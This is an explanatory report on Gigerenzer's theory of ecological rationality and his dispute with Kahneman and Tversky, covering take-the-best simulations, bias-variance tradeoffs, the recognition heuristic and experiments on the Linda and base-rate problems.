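# Ecological rationality: Gigerenzer's challenge to the heuristics-and-biases program

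## What ecological rationality is and the dispute over standards of reasoning

Ecological rationality is the theory that a rule of thumb, or heuristic, is rational to the degree that it fits the environment where someone uses it. Heuristics ignore some of the available information. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd developed the theory from the 1990s onward with the ABC Research Group, a team at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. It competes with the older and better-known heuristics-and-biases program, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the early 1970s. Both camps think that people rely on heuristics, but they disagree about when an answer that breaks a rule of logic or probability counts as an error. The disagreement matters in practice because governments have cited the program's list of errors as a reason to "nudge" citizens toward better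 choices.

### What Kahneman and Tversky claimed

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people make many intuitive judgments using a few mental shortcuts. Someone who wonders how common suicide is in a town may go by how easily cases come to mind (availability). Someone who sees a politician walk upright and briskly to the podium may judge him strong and decisive because he looks it (representativeness). People's estimates also tend to stay too close to the number they started from, even an arbitrary one (anchoring).

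Kahneman and Tversky studied mistakes to learn about the mental processes behind judgment. A mountain looks nearer on a clear day than on a hazy one, so a psychologist can infer that people use haze to judge distance. *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1996) describes their method in the same terms. They held that the heuristics are often useful, and they admitted that the study of errors had grown from a method into "a significant part of the message".

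A researcher needs a standard to call a judgment mistaken. Kahneman and Tversky sometimes compared judgments with facts, such as how often an event occurs, and sometimes used a coherence standard, which tests whether reasoning is consistent with logic, probability theory or the axioms of choice. In probability theory, for example, "A and B" cannot be more probable than "A" alone. Most participants in their Linda problem broke this rule by judging a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Gigerenzer mainly disputes findings of error that rest on a coherence standard.

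### Simon's scissors and the adaptive toolbox

Gigerenzer and Todd started from the work of Herbert Simon, the economist and cognitive scientist who introduced the idea of bounded rationality. Simon compared rational behavior to a pair of scissors. One blade is the mind, with its limited knowledge and computing power, and the other is the structure of the environment. Explaining behavior therefore requires studying both.

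Simon's example of a bounded method was satisficing. A person looking for a flat, who doesn't know what will come on the market next week, decides what would be good enough and takes the first flat that meets that standard, without calculating the best time to stop looking. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, extended the idea from the search for options to the search for information. Their fast-and-frugal heuristics specify where to look for cues (fallible pieces of information about the answer), when to stop looking, and how to decide using the cues found. They call the mind's collection of these heuristics the adaptive toolbox. They think the mind uses different heuristics for different problems, as a mechanic uses different tools for different jobs, whereas Leibniz had hoped for one calculus for all reasoning.

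*How (far) can rationality be naturalized?* (Gigerenzer and Sturm, 2011) describes a rule of thumb that depends on both an animal's abilities and its environment. An ant can estimate the size of a possible nest, such as a crack in a rock, without a yardstick. It runs around on an irregular path for a fixed time, laying a scent trail, and leaves. Later it returns, runs around again, and judges the size of the cavity by how often it crosses the old trail. In nests half as large, ants crossed the trail 1.96 times as often. The rule relies on the ant's ability to lay and smell a trail, and on the fact that paths of a given length cross more often in a smaller space.

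As Todd and Gigerenzer define the term, a heuristic is more ecologically rational the better its design matches the structure of the environment where someone uses it. The same heuristic can therefore be sensible in one environment and foolish in another. Calling a heuristic ecologically rational in a given environment means that it does better there than specified rivals, though an even better one may exist.

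Ecological rationality is easy to confuse with optimization under constraints, the view among many economists that a person should go on gathering information until the next piece is not worth the effort or expense of getting it. Todd and Gigerenzer point out that following this advice requires estimating the value of information one does not yet have, which can take more knowledge and computation than the original problem. Economists took over Simon's phrase "bounded rationality" for this view, while psychologists of bias used it to mean something close to irrationality. In *The rationality wars* (2024), a memoir in which he describes himself as a contestant and not an observer, Gigerenzer says he introduced "ecological rationality" in response to both uses.

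The economist Vernon Smith also used the term "ecological rationality" in his Nobel lecture, but for an undesigned order that grows out of norms, traditions and evolution. *Two types of ecological rationality* (Dekker and Remic, 2018) traces the difference to what each man studied. Smith ran laboratory markets, gave each trader a limit on the prices they could accept, and watched whether prices converged on the level that economic theory predicts. When they did, the result was rational even if no single trader had reasoned well. Smith attributes rationality to the system of rules and institutions, whereas Gigerenzer attributes it to an individual's strategy in its setting. This report uses Gigerenzer's sense from here on.

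### Small worlds, large worlds and the argument from success

The case against coherence as a general standard draws on Leonard Savage, the statistician who in 1954 gave Bayesian decision theory its best-known axioms. Savage limited his theory to what he called small worlds. In *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, Gigerenzer (2019) represents a small world as a pair (S, C), where S contains every possible state of the world, without overlap, and C contains the consequences of one's actions in each state. Roulette is a small world because the ball must land in one of the pockets and the rules fix what each bet then pays. A wheel with a hidden bias is still a small world, because the player knows every possible outcome and payoff and lacks only the probabilities.

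A picnic is an example of a large world, because nobody can list everything that might happen at it. Savage himself thought it "utterly beyond our power" to plan one by deciding in advance what to do in every contingency.

The theory also fails on intractable problems, where all the possibilities could in principle be listed but nobody can compute the best one. Gigerenzer's example is a presidential candidate who wants the shortest round trip through 50 cities. She has (50 − 1)!/2 routes to choose from, about 3 × 10<sup>62</sup>, and no computer could check them one by one in her lifetime. Clever algorithms do find the shortest tour for 50 cities without checking every route, but computer scientists know of no exact method whose running time stays manageable as the number of cities grows. A traveler who goes to the nearest unvisited city each time will usually get a tolerable route.

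The argument for ecological rationality is that coherence standards carry a guarantee only in small worlds, while most important decisions take place in large worlds or involve intractable problems. In those cases, one should judge reasoning by whether it succeeds, so a departure from coherence is not by itself an error.

Savage's own words support the opening premise, and so does the mathematics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, a utility function can represent those choices. They did not prove that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms. Gigerenzer goes further and conjectures that the axioms have no normative force at all outside small worlds. His argument does not need so strong a claim, and a rule can be decent advice even in situations where no proof supports it.

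Gigerenzer concedes that nobody can count how many problems are large worlds, since that would require a list of every problem a person could meet. Instead, he gives examples from medicine, finance and other fields, and cites a review of scheduling problems that classed 84% as intractable and 9% as tractable. These percentages cover types of problem, classified by how their difficulty grows with size, so they don't show that a particular manager with six deliveries to schedule couldn't find the best schedule. Career choices and new businesses do seem to be large worlds, since it is hard to think of one whose possible outcomes anyone could list.

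Judging reasoning by its success replaces coherence with what psychologists call correspondence criteria, which assess a judgment against the world by its accuracy, its speed and how few cues it needed. Todd and Gigerenzer show that a rule can violate coherence and still succeed. One of their simplest rules checks cues in random order and decides by the first one that distinguishes between two options. It can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which violates transitivity, yet it makes fairly accurate inferences in some environments.

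The 2019 argument does not settle the cases that started the dispute. Many of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments used written problems in which the experimenter had already fixed the options, and often the numbers too. These look like small worlds, where the argument, by design, does not challenge coherence. To contest the verdict on these cases, Gigerenzer needed other arguments, which he had been making for years.

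### Single events, narrow norms and vague heuristics

In 1996, *Psychological Review* published Kahneman and Tversky's defense of their work alongside a reply, Gigerenzer (1996), *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*. One disagreement concerned single events. Frequentist statisticians define probability as long-run relative frequency, so they refuse to assign one to a single event, such as whether Linda is a bank teller. Bayesians treat probability as degree of belief and require those beliefs to obey the axioms of probability. Gigerenzer objects to researchers holding participants to one side of this open dispute among statisticians, though he does not object to anyone being a Bayesian. Gigerenzer (2001) adds that a question about a single event leaves out the reference class, the group of cases to which the probability refers, so people supply their own and may answer different questions.

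Kahneman and Tversky replied that this objection applies to only two of the twelve biases in their best-known article, from 1974. The others concern judgments such as estimates of quantities and frequencies, where one can look up the true value. Gigerenzer counted thirteen biases, five of them with at least one example of a single-event probability, so even by his count the objection does not apply to most of them.

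His broader charge is that Kahneman and Tversky relied on "narrow norms". A working statistician, he says, studies what a problem is about before choosing a model, whereas they picked a rule, such as the conjunction rule, and filled in a story afterward. He calls their norms "content-blind". In ordinary English, "probable" can mean plausible, and a reader may take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist. Kahneman and Tversky had pointed out that people do apply the conjunction rule to single events when asked whether a person is more likely to die within a week or within a year. Gigerenzer replies that, for a patient already close to death, a sensible listener takes the question to mean "this week or the rest of the year?" and says this week.

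The example is good, but it proves less than Gigerenzer wants. If a listener hears the question that way, probability theory permits the answer, so the experimenter has misread it and the conjunction rule still stands. Kahneman and Tversky accused Gigerenzer of "normative agnosticism", the view that no norms exist for such judgments. In *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, the philosopher Peter Vranas (2000) found Gigerenzer's position much milder. On this reading, Gigerenzer accepts that norms for single cases may well exist, but objects that researchers assumed them without argument.

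Gigerenzer criticized "vague heuristics" as explanations. When people give too little weight to base rates (how common something is in the population), psychologists blame representativeness. When people give base rates too much weight, the same psychologists can say that they anchored on them, so the two labels can be applied to either result but cannot be used to predict which will occur. Kahneman and Tversky answered that representativeness needs no prior definition because one can measure it. They had asked some people to rank occupations by how well a personality sketch matched the stereotype, and others to rank the same occupations by probability. The two rankings were nearly identical. They could have differed, so representativeness is a testable explanation, at least in this kind of experiment. But psychologists still cannot use it to predict when people will judge by resemblance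 and when by something else, which was the larger part of Gigerenzer's complaint.

### Does incoherence cost anything?

One traditional defense of coherence, which does not depend on these arguments about meaning, is that incoherent people will lose money. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she holds A, she will pay a little to swap it for C, then to swap C for B, and then to swap B for A. She now has A again but less money. Philosophers call such a person a money pump.

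Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig searched the research literature in 2016 for evidence that such losses happen. Gigerenzer, reporting his own team's work, says that no one became a money pump in more than 100 studies of intransitive preferences. The team found over 1,000 articles on preference reversals, in which people's ranking of two options reverses depending on how the experimenter asks for it. Only four of these had tested whether the reversals cost people anything. In those four, the reversals and their costs largely disappeared once people faced trading losses or financial feedback. Hundreds of studies of framing, where the wording of a choice changes the answer, also yielded little or no evidence of losses.

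Gigerenzer warns against treating a lack of evidence that incoherence harms people as evidence that it doesn't. The figure of four in a thousand shows that, for preference reversals at least, hardly anyone had looked. The four tests can also support either side. If people drop their reversals when the reversals begin to cost them money, then incoherence can be expensive, and people notice. The search does weaken the inference from "participants broke an axiom" to "participants would be better off with help", because researchers had mostly not tested whether breaking the axiom harmed them.

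Few studies have directly measured the link between coherence and accuracy. Gigerenzer and two colleagues surveyed 133 economists about a prostate cancer screening test and found no positive correlation between how coherent a respondent's beliefs were and how many of them were true. The most consistent economist held the most false beliefs. This is only one survey on one topic, but it is the right kind of evidence.

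### Objections to the ecological standard

In 2002, the philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop named the dispute the "rationality wars" and said they thought it largely unnecessary. In their view, the two camps barely disagree apart from their rhetoric, because both accept that people reason well in some conditions and badly in others. Gigerenzer summarizes this view as one side calling the glass half empty and the other calling it half full. He replies that the philosophers missed the point, because the dispute is about what should count as good reasoning.

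Those who think the two sides largely agree have a case on matters of fact. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1996 that heuristics are often useful and that the form of a question changes how people think about it, and they believed Gigerenzer agreed. But the two sides could accept the same percentages for the Linda problem and still disagree about whether anyone had made a mistake, and collecting more answers would not settle that disagreement.

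Other critics accept Gigerenzer's findings but deny that they threaten the classical norms. In *Blame the Norm*, Boudry, Vlerick and McKay imagine an engineer who builds robots for a distant planet and gives them crude rules that she knows will work there, which the robots follow blindly. Nobody would conclude that statistics had failed, because the engineer used statistics to choose the rules. Natural selection, they argue, plays the engineer's role for us. In other cases the norm does not apply. A footballer who varies his penalty kicks at random is not incoherent, because a perfectly rational player would do the same to fool the goalkeeper.

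Gigerenzer and Sturm had already answered a version of this objection, which holds that a norm can be justified and still be the wrong one to apply in a given case. They reply that the objection is only a promise until the critic shows, in each case, that a better-justified optimizing method exists. Where a simple rule uses less information and is also more accurate, they see no sense in which the complex method remains the ideal. This is a fair reply about methods such as regression, but it is weaker against probability theory, which Gigerenzer's own group uses to explain why the simple rules do better. Perhaps the theorist has to be coherent but the decision-maker often does not. Both sides can accept that position, and it is enough to clear many of the people in the experiments of the charge of irrationality.

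Judging whether a heuristic succeeds also requires a standard. Accuracy presupposes a right answer, so researchers test heuristics on questions whose answers they can look up, such as the populations of cities. Different kinds of accuracy can also conflict, as when a doctor can catch more sick patients only by alarming more healthy ones, and speed may matter more than either. Todd and Gigerenzer are right that the balance depends on the situation, but someone still has to choose it. Gigerenzer describes his theory as a formal version of means–end rationality. It takes goals as given and provides no way to decide which of two goals a person should give up.

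The last worry is that "fits its environment" might mean only "worked". If researchers may describe the environment after seeing the result, they can count any success as fit and any failure as mismatch. They can avoid this by stating the relevant features beforehand, as Gigerenzer does for some rules. Take-the-best checks cues in order of validity and decides on the first that distinguishes the options. It will always agree with a weighted sum of the same cues, taken in the same order, if each cue's weight exceeds the sum of all the weights after it, as with 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛. Anyone can check that condition before seeing how the rule performs, so in this case the claim of fit can turn out to be false. Many other cases still lacked such a description when Todd and Gigerenzer wrote that the field had no well-developed language for the structure of environments. Even where the condition is known,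 a researcher has the data and can compute the weights, while a person in a large world usually has neither. Researchers may therefore be able to use the theory to identify environments where a rule will do well, without it giving that person a way to know whether she is in one.

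## Evidence from mathematics and simulation on the accuracy of simple rules

Researchers can assess the accuracy of a simple rule without human participants, either by comparing it with standard statistical methods in computer simulations or by proving that, under stated conditions, it will do at least as well as a rival. Neither approach shows whether people use the rule. Most of this work concerns take-the-best, which decides between two options on a single cue.

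### Take-the-best and the German cities

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, set out take-the-best for questions such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. A person who follows it goes through these steps:

1. If you recognize only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognize neither, guess.
2. If you recognize both, recall whether each city has the most valid cue.
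3. If one city has it and the other doesn't, or you don't know whether the other does, stop and choose the city that has it.
4. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the next most valid cue. If no cues remain, guess.

A cue's validity depends only on the pairs in which one city has the cue and the other lacks it. If the cue points to the larger city in R of these pairs and to the smaller city in W, its validity is R/(R + W). Having a major-league soccer team has a validity of .87, because the city with the team is larger in 87% of such pairs.

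Gigerenzer and Goldstein used nine cues. The first four were being the national capital (1.00), having hosted an exposition (.91), having a major-league soccer team (.87) and being on the intercity train line (.78). The first two cues don't distinguish Bremen from Duisburg, because neither city is the capital or has hosted an exposition. Bremen has a soccer team and Duisburg does not, so the rule picks Bremen as the larger city and stops before checking the train line. Bremen is in fact larger, with 551,219 inhabitants to Duisburg's 535,447.

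The same cue gives the wrong answer for Bochum and Duisburg, since Bochum has a team but is the smaller city, with 396,486 inhabitants. The two cities match on the other eight cues, so any method that counts a soccer team in a city's favor would make the same mistake.

The contest covered all 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which make 3,403 pairs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated 252,000 people who differed in how many cities they recognized and how much they knew about them. They compared take-the-best with five methods that use every cue. The best known of these was multiple regression, which finds the weights that best predict population, allowing for overlap between cues. Averaged over all levels of knowledge, take-the-best got 65.8% of the pairs right and regression 65.7%. Take-the-best used an average of 5.9 of the 20 cue values (nine cues plus recognition for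 each of two cities).

Take The Best and regression were about equally accurate. When the simulated people knew every cue value for the cities they recognized, regression was slightly ahead, at .694 to .691. Gigerenzer and Goldstein learned just before publication that regression does slightly better if it predicts the cities' ranks instead of their populations. Take The Best has a much larger advantage in how few cue values it needs, but this saves time only if the mind retrieves facts one after another. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, point out that a brain working in parallel could combine all the cues just as quickly.

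Two of the rivals did much worse, at .623 and .621, because of how they treated unrecognized cities. Both added a point for each cue a city had and subtracted one for each it lacked, though one weighted the points by validity. Most cities lack most of the cues. With unweighted points, a recognized city with two of the nine cues would score 1 (for being recognized) + 2 − 7 = −4, while an unrecognized city would score −1. The models therefore often chose the unrecognized city, although Gigerenzer and Goldstein had built the simulation so that the recognized city was larger about 80% of the time. Once they made both models follow step 1, the deficit disappeared.

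Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated the regression weights from the populations of the same 83 cities they used to test regression. This gave regression an advantage, but the contest could not show which method predicts new cases better when fitted to a limited sample.

### Twenty data sets and new cases

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran such a test in 1999, on 20 data sets about subjects such as homelessness in American cities, house prices, professors' salaries and dropout rates in Chicago high schools. They split each data set in half, let every method learn from one half, tested it on the other, and repeated this 1,000 times. Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages:

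| Method | Cues used | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Tallying (adds up the cues with equal weights) | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Minimalist (take-the-best with the cues in random order) | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the known data best, but take-the-best was three percentage points more accurate than regression on new data. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences to predict the result, experienced theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse.

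The three-point lead depends on a simplification. Many of the cues were numbers, such as a city's unemployment rate, which the team had turned into yes-or-no cues by splitting them at the median. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig report in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* that take-the-best and regression both scored 76% when they used the original numbers. The simplification had lowered regression's score by eight points and take-the-best's by five. The tie is still striking because two cities almost always differ at least slightly on a numerical cue, so take-the-best comes close to using only the best cue for every decision.

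Some Bayesian methods beat take-the-best even on the yes-or-no cues. Naive Bayes, which treats each cue as independent evidence, scored 73%. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) also compares take-the-best with a Bayesian network, which estimates how the cues depend on one another and took days to compute. The network was the most accurate method, and take-the-best was within three percentage points of it.

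### Bias and variance

Regression had all the information that take-the-best had, and more, but it predicted new data less accurately because it overfitted. Any sample contains chance variation as well as lasting patterns, and a flexible method fits both.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, illustrate overfitting with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomial curves to random samples of 30 days. Higher-degree polynomials, which can have more bends, fitted the samples more closely. But degree-4 polynomials best predicted the temperatures on the other days, and higher-degree ones did worse.

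Statisticians divide the error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose someone draws many samples of the same size and fits the same kind of model to each. Bias is the difference between the average of the fitted models and the true pattern. Variance is how widely the models scatter around their average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict.

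Gigerenzer and Brighton then invented a location whose true temperature pattern was a degree-3 curve and added noise. A degree-10 curve can match that pattern and so has no bias, whereas a degree-2 curve is biased however much data it gets. With 30 noisy observations, the degree-2 curve still predicted better because it changed less from one sample to the next. Variance matters most when observations are few or noisy, so these conditions favor simple methods.

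Take-the-best keeps variance down by ignoring how the cues overlap. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a "greedy" version that works out, after each cue, which remaining cue is most valid for the pairs still undecided. On the German cities, the greedy version predicted new cases less accurately. In two artificial environments they built, take-the-best beat the greedy version in one and lost in the other, and nearly all of the difference in both cases came from variance. Ignoring the overlap can therefore make predictions worse, even when take-the-best has no bias.

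### Conditions on the environment

Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage, members of Gigerenzer's group, proved that take-the-best and a weighted sum of the cues make the same choices if each cue's weight exceeds the sum of all the weights after it. Suppose four cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. A city with only the first cue scores 8 and a city with the other three scores 7, so the later cues can never outweigh the first. If the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, a city with only the first cue scores 4 and a city with the second and third scores 5, so take-the-best would choose the first city and the weighted sum would choose the second.

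Martignon and Hoffrage proved that if the best linear rule (a weighted sum of cues) for an environment meets the condition, take-the-best matches that rule's accuracy but cannot exceed it. The theorem doesn't cover nonlinear methods. Only 4 of the 20 data sets had weights that met the condition, so it cannot explain why take-the-best was more accurate than regression on average.

The theorem also does not account for learning. In the artificial environment where take-the-best was less accurate than its greedy version, the weights fell steeply, so take-the-best had no bias. It was less accurate because what it learned varied more from sample to sample.

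Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and Martignon proved a stronger result, which gives conditions under which no method can do better than take-the-best with the same cues. The cues must be independent of one another once the right answer is fixed. Each cue's odds, v/(1 − v), where v is its validity, must also exceed the product of the odds of all later cues. Validities of .9, .7 and .6 meet this second condition, since they give odds of 9, 2.3 and 1.5, and 9 is more than 2.3 × 1.5, or about 3.5. The German cities do not meet it, because the exposition cue has odds of about 10, while the odds of the soccer and train cues alone multiply to about 24. Take-the-best did well on the cities even though this result does not guarantee that it is optimal there.

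The relative accuracy of simple rules also depends on the number of cues. It takes at least log₂ N yes-or-no cues to give each of N objects its own pattern of answers, so eight objects need at least three. Gigerenzer and colleagues call information scarce when there are no more than log₂ N cues. Members of the group counted through the possible cases with fewer than 1,000 objects and found that take-the-best is more accurate than tallying in most environments with scarce information. Tallying improves as cues are added, because later cues can correct the mistakes of earlier ones, and it makes no errors when it has every possible imperfect cue.

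### When recognizing fewer things helps

Less information can also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to overfitting. In *Models of Ecological Rationality*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer studied the recognition heuristic, which is the first step of take-the-best used on its own. Someone who recognizes everything cannot use it.

Suppose a person must compare pairs drawn from N items and recognizes n of them. Her expected accuracy is

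P(one recognized) × α + P(neither recognized) × ½ + P(both recognized) × β

Here α, the recognition validity, is how often the recognized item is the right answer when she recognizes only one of the two items. The knowledge validity, β, is how often she is right when she recognizes both and has to use other knowledge. She guesses when she recognizes neither.

Suppose there are 100 items (N = 100), and a person chooses correctly 80% of the time when she recognizes only one item in a pair (α = .8), 60% when she recognizes both (β = .6) and 50% when she recognizes neither and has to guess. If she recognizes 50 items, she recognizes exactly one item in 50.5% of the pairs, neither in 24.7% and both in 24.7%. Her overall accuracy is .505 × .8 + .247 × .5 + .247 × .6, or 67.6%. If she recognizes all 100, her accuracy is only 60%, because she recognizes both items in every pair. Her accuracy peaks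 at about 68% when she recognizes around 60 items.

The reason is easiest to see when someone who recognizes 99 items learns the last one. This changes 99 pairs from "one recognized" to "both recognized", and her accuracy on them drops from 80% to 60%. If the validities stay fixed, some loss of this kind always occurs when α is greater than β.

The result depends on the assumption that α and β stay the same however many items a person recognizes. Pachur, in *Recognition-based inference*, states this as a condition of Goldstein and Gigerenzer's analysis. This is a strong assumption because people who have heard of more cities may well know more about them. If the person who recognizes all 100 items had a knowledge validity of .7 instead of .6, she would score 70% and beat the one who recognizes 50.

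*Evidence for and against a simple interpretation of the less-is-more effect* reports data on the recognition validity, α. The recognition heuristic was more accurate for people who recognized almost none or almost all of the cities than for people in between, so α was not constant either. The 1996 simulation also produced a less-is-more effect, with accuracy peaking at about 77% before the simulated people recognized every city. But Gigerenzer and Goldstein had fixed α at about .8 for every level of recognition, so that result depends on part of the same assumption. The algebra proves that the effect is possible, but finding out how often it occurs requires measurements of real people.

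### Contests with learning algorithms

Regression is an old method and a fairly weak benchmark. Chater and colleagues used the German cities task to compare take-the-best with a small neural network, two methods that judge new pairs by their similarity to remembered ones, and C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. Take-the-best was at least as accurate as the other methods when trained on up to 40% of the examples, and slightly less accurate when trained on more. They concluded that the methods perform too similarly on this task for take-the-best's success to be strong evidence that the mind uses it.

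Their test rewarded overfitting because it scored every method on all 6,806 comparisons (each pair in both orders), including the ones the method had trained on. Henry Brighton, a member of Gigerenzer's group, repeated the test in 2006 and scored the methods only on cases they had not seen. Take-the-best then came first at every sample size, and an analysis of 20 data sets mostly gave the same result.

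Other critics objected that take-the-best looks simple only because someone has already put the cues in order. Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson counted 30,627 comparisons to order nine cues for 83 cities. Katsikopoulos and colleagues replied by training the methods on only 2 to 10 objects. With the cues' original numerical values, take-the-best reached 74% accuracy after training on seven objects, two points below its score with half of the data. It led the next-best method by at least five points for training sets of five to ten objects.

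The cue order it learned from such small samples was usually poor, but this hardly affected accuracy. Knowing each cue's direction (for example, whether high unemployment goes with more or less homelessness) mattered much more. Two objects were enough to get a cue's direction right about 60% of the time, and ten objects about 80%.

A more serious challenge comes from methods that reduce the influence of uncertain information without discarding it. Ridge regression shrinks the weights of ordinary regression toward zero, which adds some bias but reduces variance by more. Gigerenzer and Brighton themselves cite it as an example of useful bias. Chater and colleagues mention simulations by Persson and Juslin in which ridge regression beat take-the-best on small amounts of data, the condition in which simple rules should do best.

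Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love developed this objection in 2018. They showed that tallying and take-the-best are extreme cases of Bayesian models, with prior assumptions so strong that the data cannot change certain features of the answer. Models with moderately strong assumptions generally predicted best, so Parpart and her colleagues argued that giving information less weight is better than ignoring it. If they are right, ignoring information is a crude way to control variance, though it can still beat ordinary regression and a person can do it without a computer.

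Sample size also mattered in later contests. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) tests a version of take-the-best that learns which cue orders and directions are probable. This version beat logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, on every benchmark except a large data set on mileage, where logistic regression won at all but the smallest training size.

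Simple rules have also beaten newer methods. The hiatus heuristic counts a customer as inactive after a fixed period without a purchase, such as nine months. *Why we need biased AI* (2022) cites a study of 60 data sets by Artinger, Gigerenzer and others, in which this heuristic was more accurate than random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The result covers only one rule and one kind of prediction, so it doesn't show that simple rules beat random forests in general.

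Very large neural networks complicate the link between simplicity and accuracy. In the temperature example, prediction gets worse as the curve becomes more flexible. But once a network is large enough to fit its training data perfectly, making it even larger often improves its predictions, a pattern called double descent. Error still divides into bias, variance and noise, but a model with many adjustable parameters does not always have high variance.

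## Evidence from laboratory experiments on how people reason

Experiments with human participants bear on two claims behind ecological rationality. One is that many reported biases come from how researchers pose their questions. The other is that people actually use the heuristics that did well in the simulations.

### The Linda problem in probabilities and frequencies

Participants in Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then ranked statements about her by probability. Most broke the conjunction rule by ranking "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to representativeness, because Linda resembles a typical feminist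 bank teller more than a typical bank teller.

Gigerenzer argued that such errors largely disappear when the question asks for frequencies. His version of the problem says that 100 people fit Linda's description and asks how many are bank tellers and how many are bank tellers active in the feminist movement. The online essay *So You Think You're a Bayesian?* recounts results Gigerenzer published in 1993, in which only 22% of participants gave a higher number for the feminist bank tellers.

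Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that they had already reported this effect in 1983. They had described a health survey of 100 men and asked how many had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one. When participants answered in percentages, 65% gave the second group a higher figure than the first. When they answered with counts of men, 25% did, and reversing the order of the questions cut this to 11%. Kahneman and Tversky thought counts help people picture the men as tokens or areas, so that they notice one group lies inside the other. If so, counts should help only people who can compare the two groups.

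Kahneman and Tversky asked Stanford students about 1,000 women like Linda. Some students estimated both how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. Of these, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule, meaning they did not give a higher number for feminist bank tellers. When separate groups estimated one number each, the median answer was "13–20" for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers. No individual student in these groups broke the rule, because each gave only one estimate. Kahneman and Tversky compared this design to a drug trial, which can show that one drug works better than another although no patient takes both.

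They also cited an experiment in which the same people made both frequency judgments and still erred. Participants estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of text have "n" as their sixth letter and, later in the questionnaire, how many end in "ing". Their median estimate for "ing" was nearly three times higher, though every such word has "n" as its sixth letter. Gigerenzer replied that he had never claimed frequencies make all illusions disappear, and that he had proposed models of when frequency judgments are valid.

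### The joint experiments of 2001

Ralph Hertwig, a member of Gigerenzer's group, offered another explanation for the result with separate groups. In ordinary English, "we invited friends and colleagues" includes friends who are not colleagues, so some students may have read "bank tellers and active feminists" as everyone in either group. He asked students in Munich about 1,000 women like Linda. On average they estimated 132 bank tellers, 337 "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Thirty percent of those who got the "and" wording spontaneously asked which meaning the experimenter intended.

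Kahneman accepted that "and" can be ambiguous but doubted that his participants had misread it. He and Hertwig agreed to run experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments in which each participant judged only one of the key categories. Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he expected to remove the conjunction effect. Kahneman expected the effect to persist with that wording. Both expected that replacing "and are" with "who are" would remove it.

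The experiments differed mainly in how many other categories, such as high school teachers, participants had to judge as well. These are the average estimates per 100 women, with an asterisk where the estimate was significantly higher than the one for bank tellers:

| Other categories to judge | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" | "who are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24.6 | 39.9* | 40.2* | 34.6* |
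| None | 21.4 | 30.4* | 21.8 | 23.1 |
| Five, ranked before estimating | 14.3 | 26.4* | 22.8* | not tested |

Nobody had predicted this pattern. When participants also judged other categories, the clear wording "and are" produced as large an effect as "and", so Kahneman concluded that ambiguity could not explain the effect in that case. He suggested that comparing categories leads people to imagine a typical member of each, whereas a single question leaves them free to analyze the words. He admitted that he had thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and proposed testing it by giving participants a distracting task.

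Hertwig blamed the other categories themselves. Adding five of them lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 but barely changed the "and are" estimate, so a researcher can make the effect appear or vanish by choosing what else to ask. His numbers are right, but they are also evidence that people's estimates depend heavily on what else is on the page and that the estimate for a part can exceed the estimate for the whole, which is more or less what Kahneman and Tversky had said. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity is only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman conceded that people had overridden representativeness under some conditions in the experiments.

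### Base rates and confidence

In their best-known demonstration of base-rate neglect, Kahneman and Tversky gave participants short personality descriptions and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. They told some participants that the descriptions were drawn at random from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others that the set had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The two groups' answers differed by only about 5 percentage points.

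In *Presentation and Content* (1988), Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank suspected that participants did not take the random draw seriously. They repeated the experiment with 97 students in Konstanz and let about half of them draw the descriptions from an urn. Each urn secretly held ten copies of one description, so that everybody judged the same six people. The base rate shifted the average answer by 9.8 points among students who were only told about the random draw, and by 17.3 points among those who did the drawing. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the base rate and 1 means using it as Bayes' rule requires, the first group scored .35 and the second .63.

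The clearest change came with a description written to give no clue to the man's profession. Someone who learns nothing from it should answer 30% in one condition and 70% in the other, a gap of 40 points. The students' answers differed by 1.2 points without the urn and 17.8 points with it. A second experiment asked about soccer, where people are used to revising a first guess, and the answers were indistinguishable from those given by Bayes' rule.

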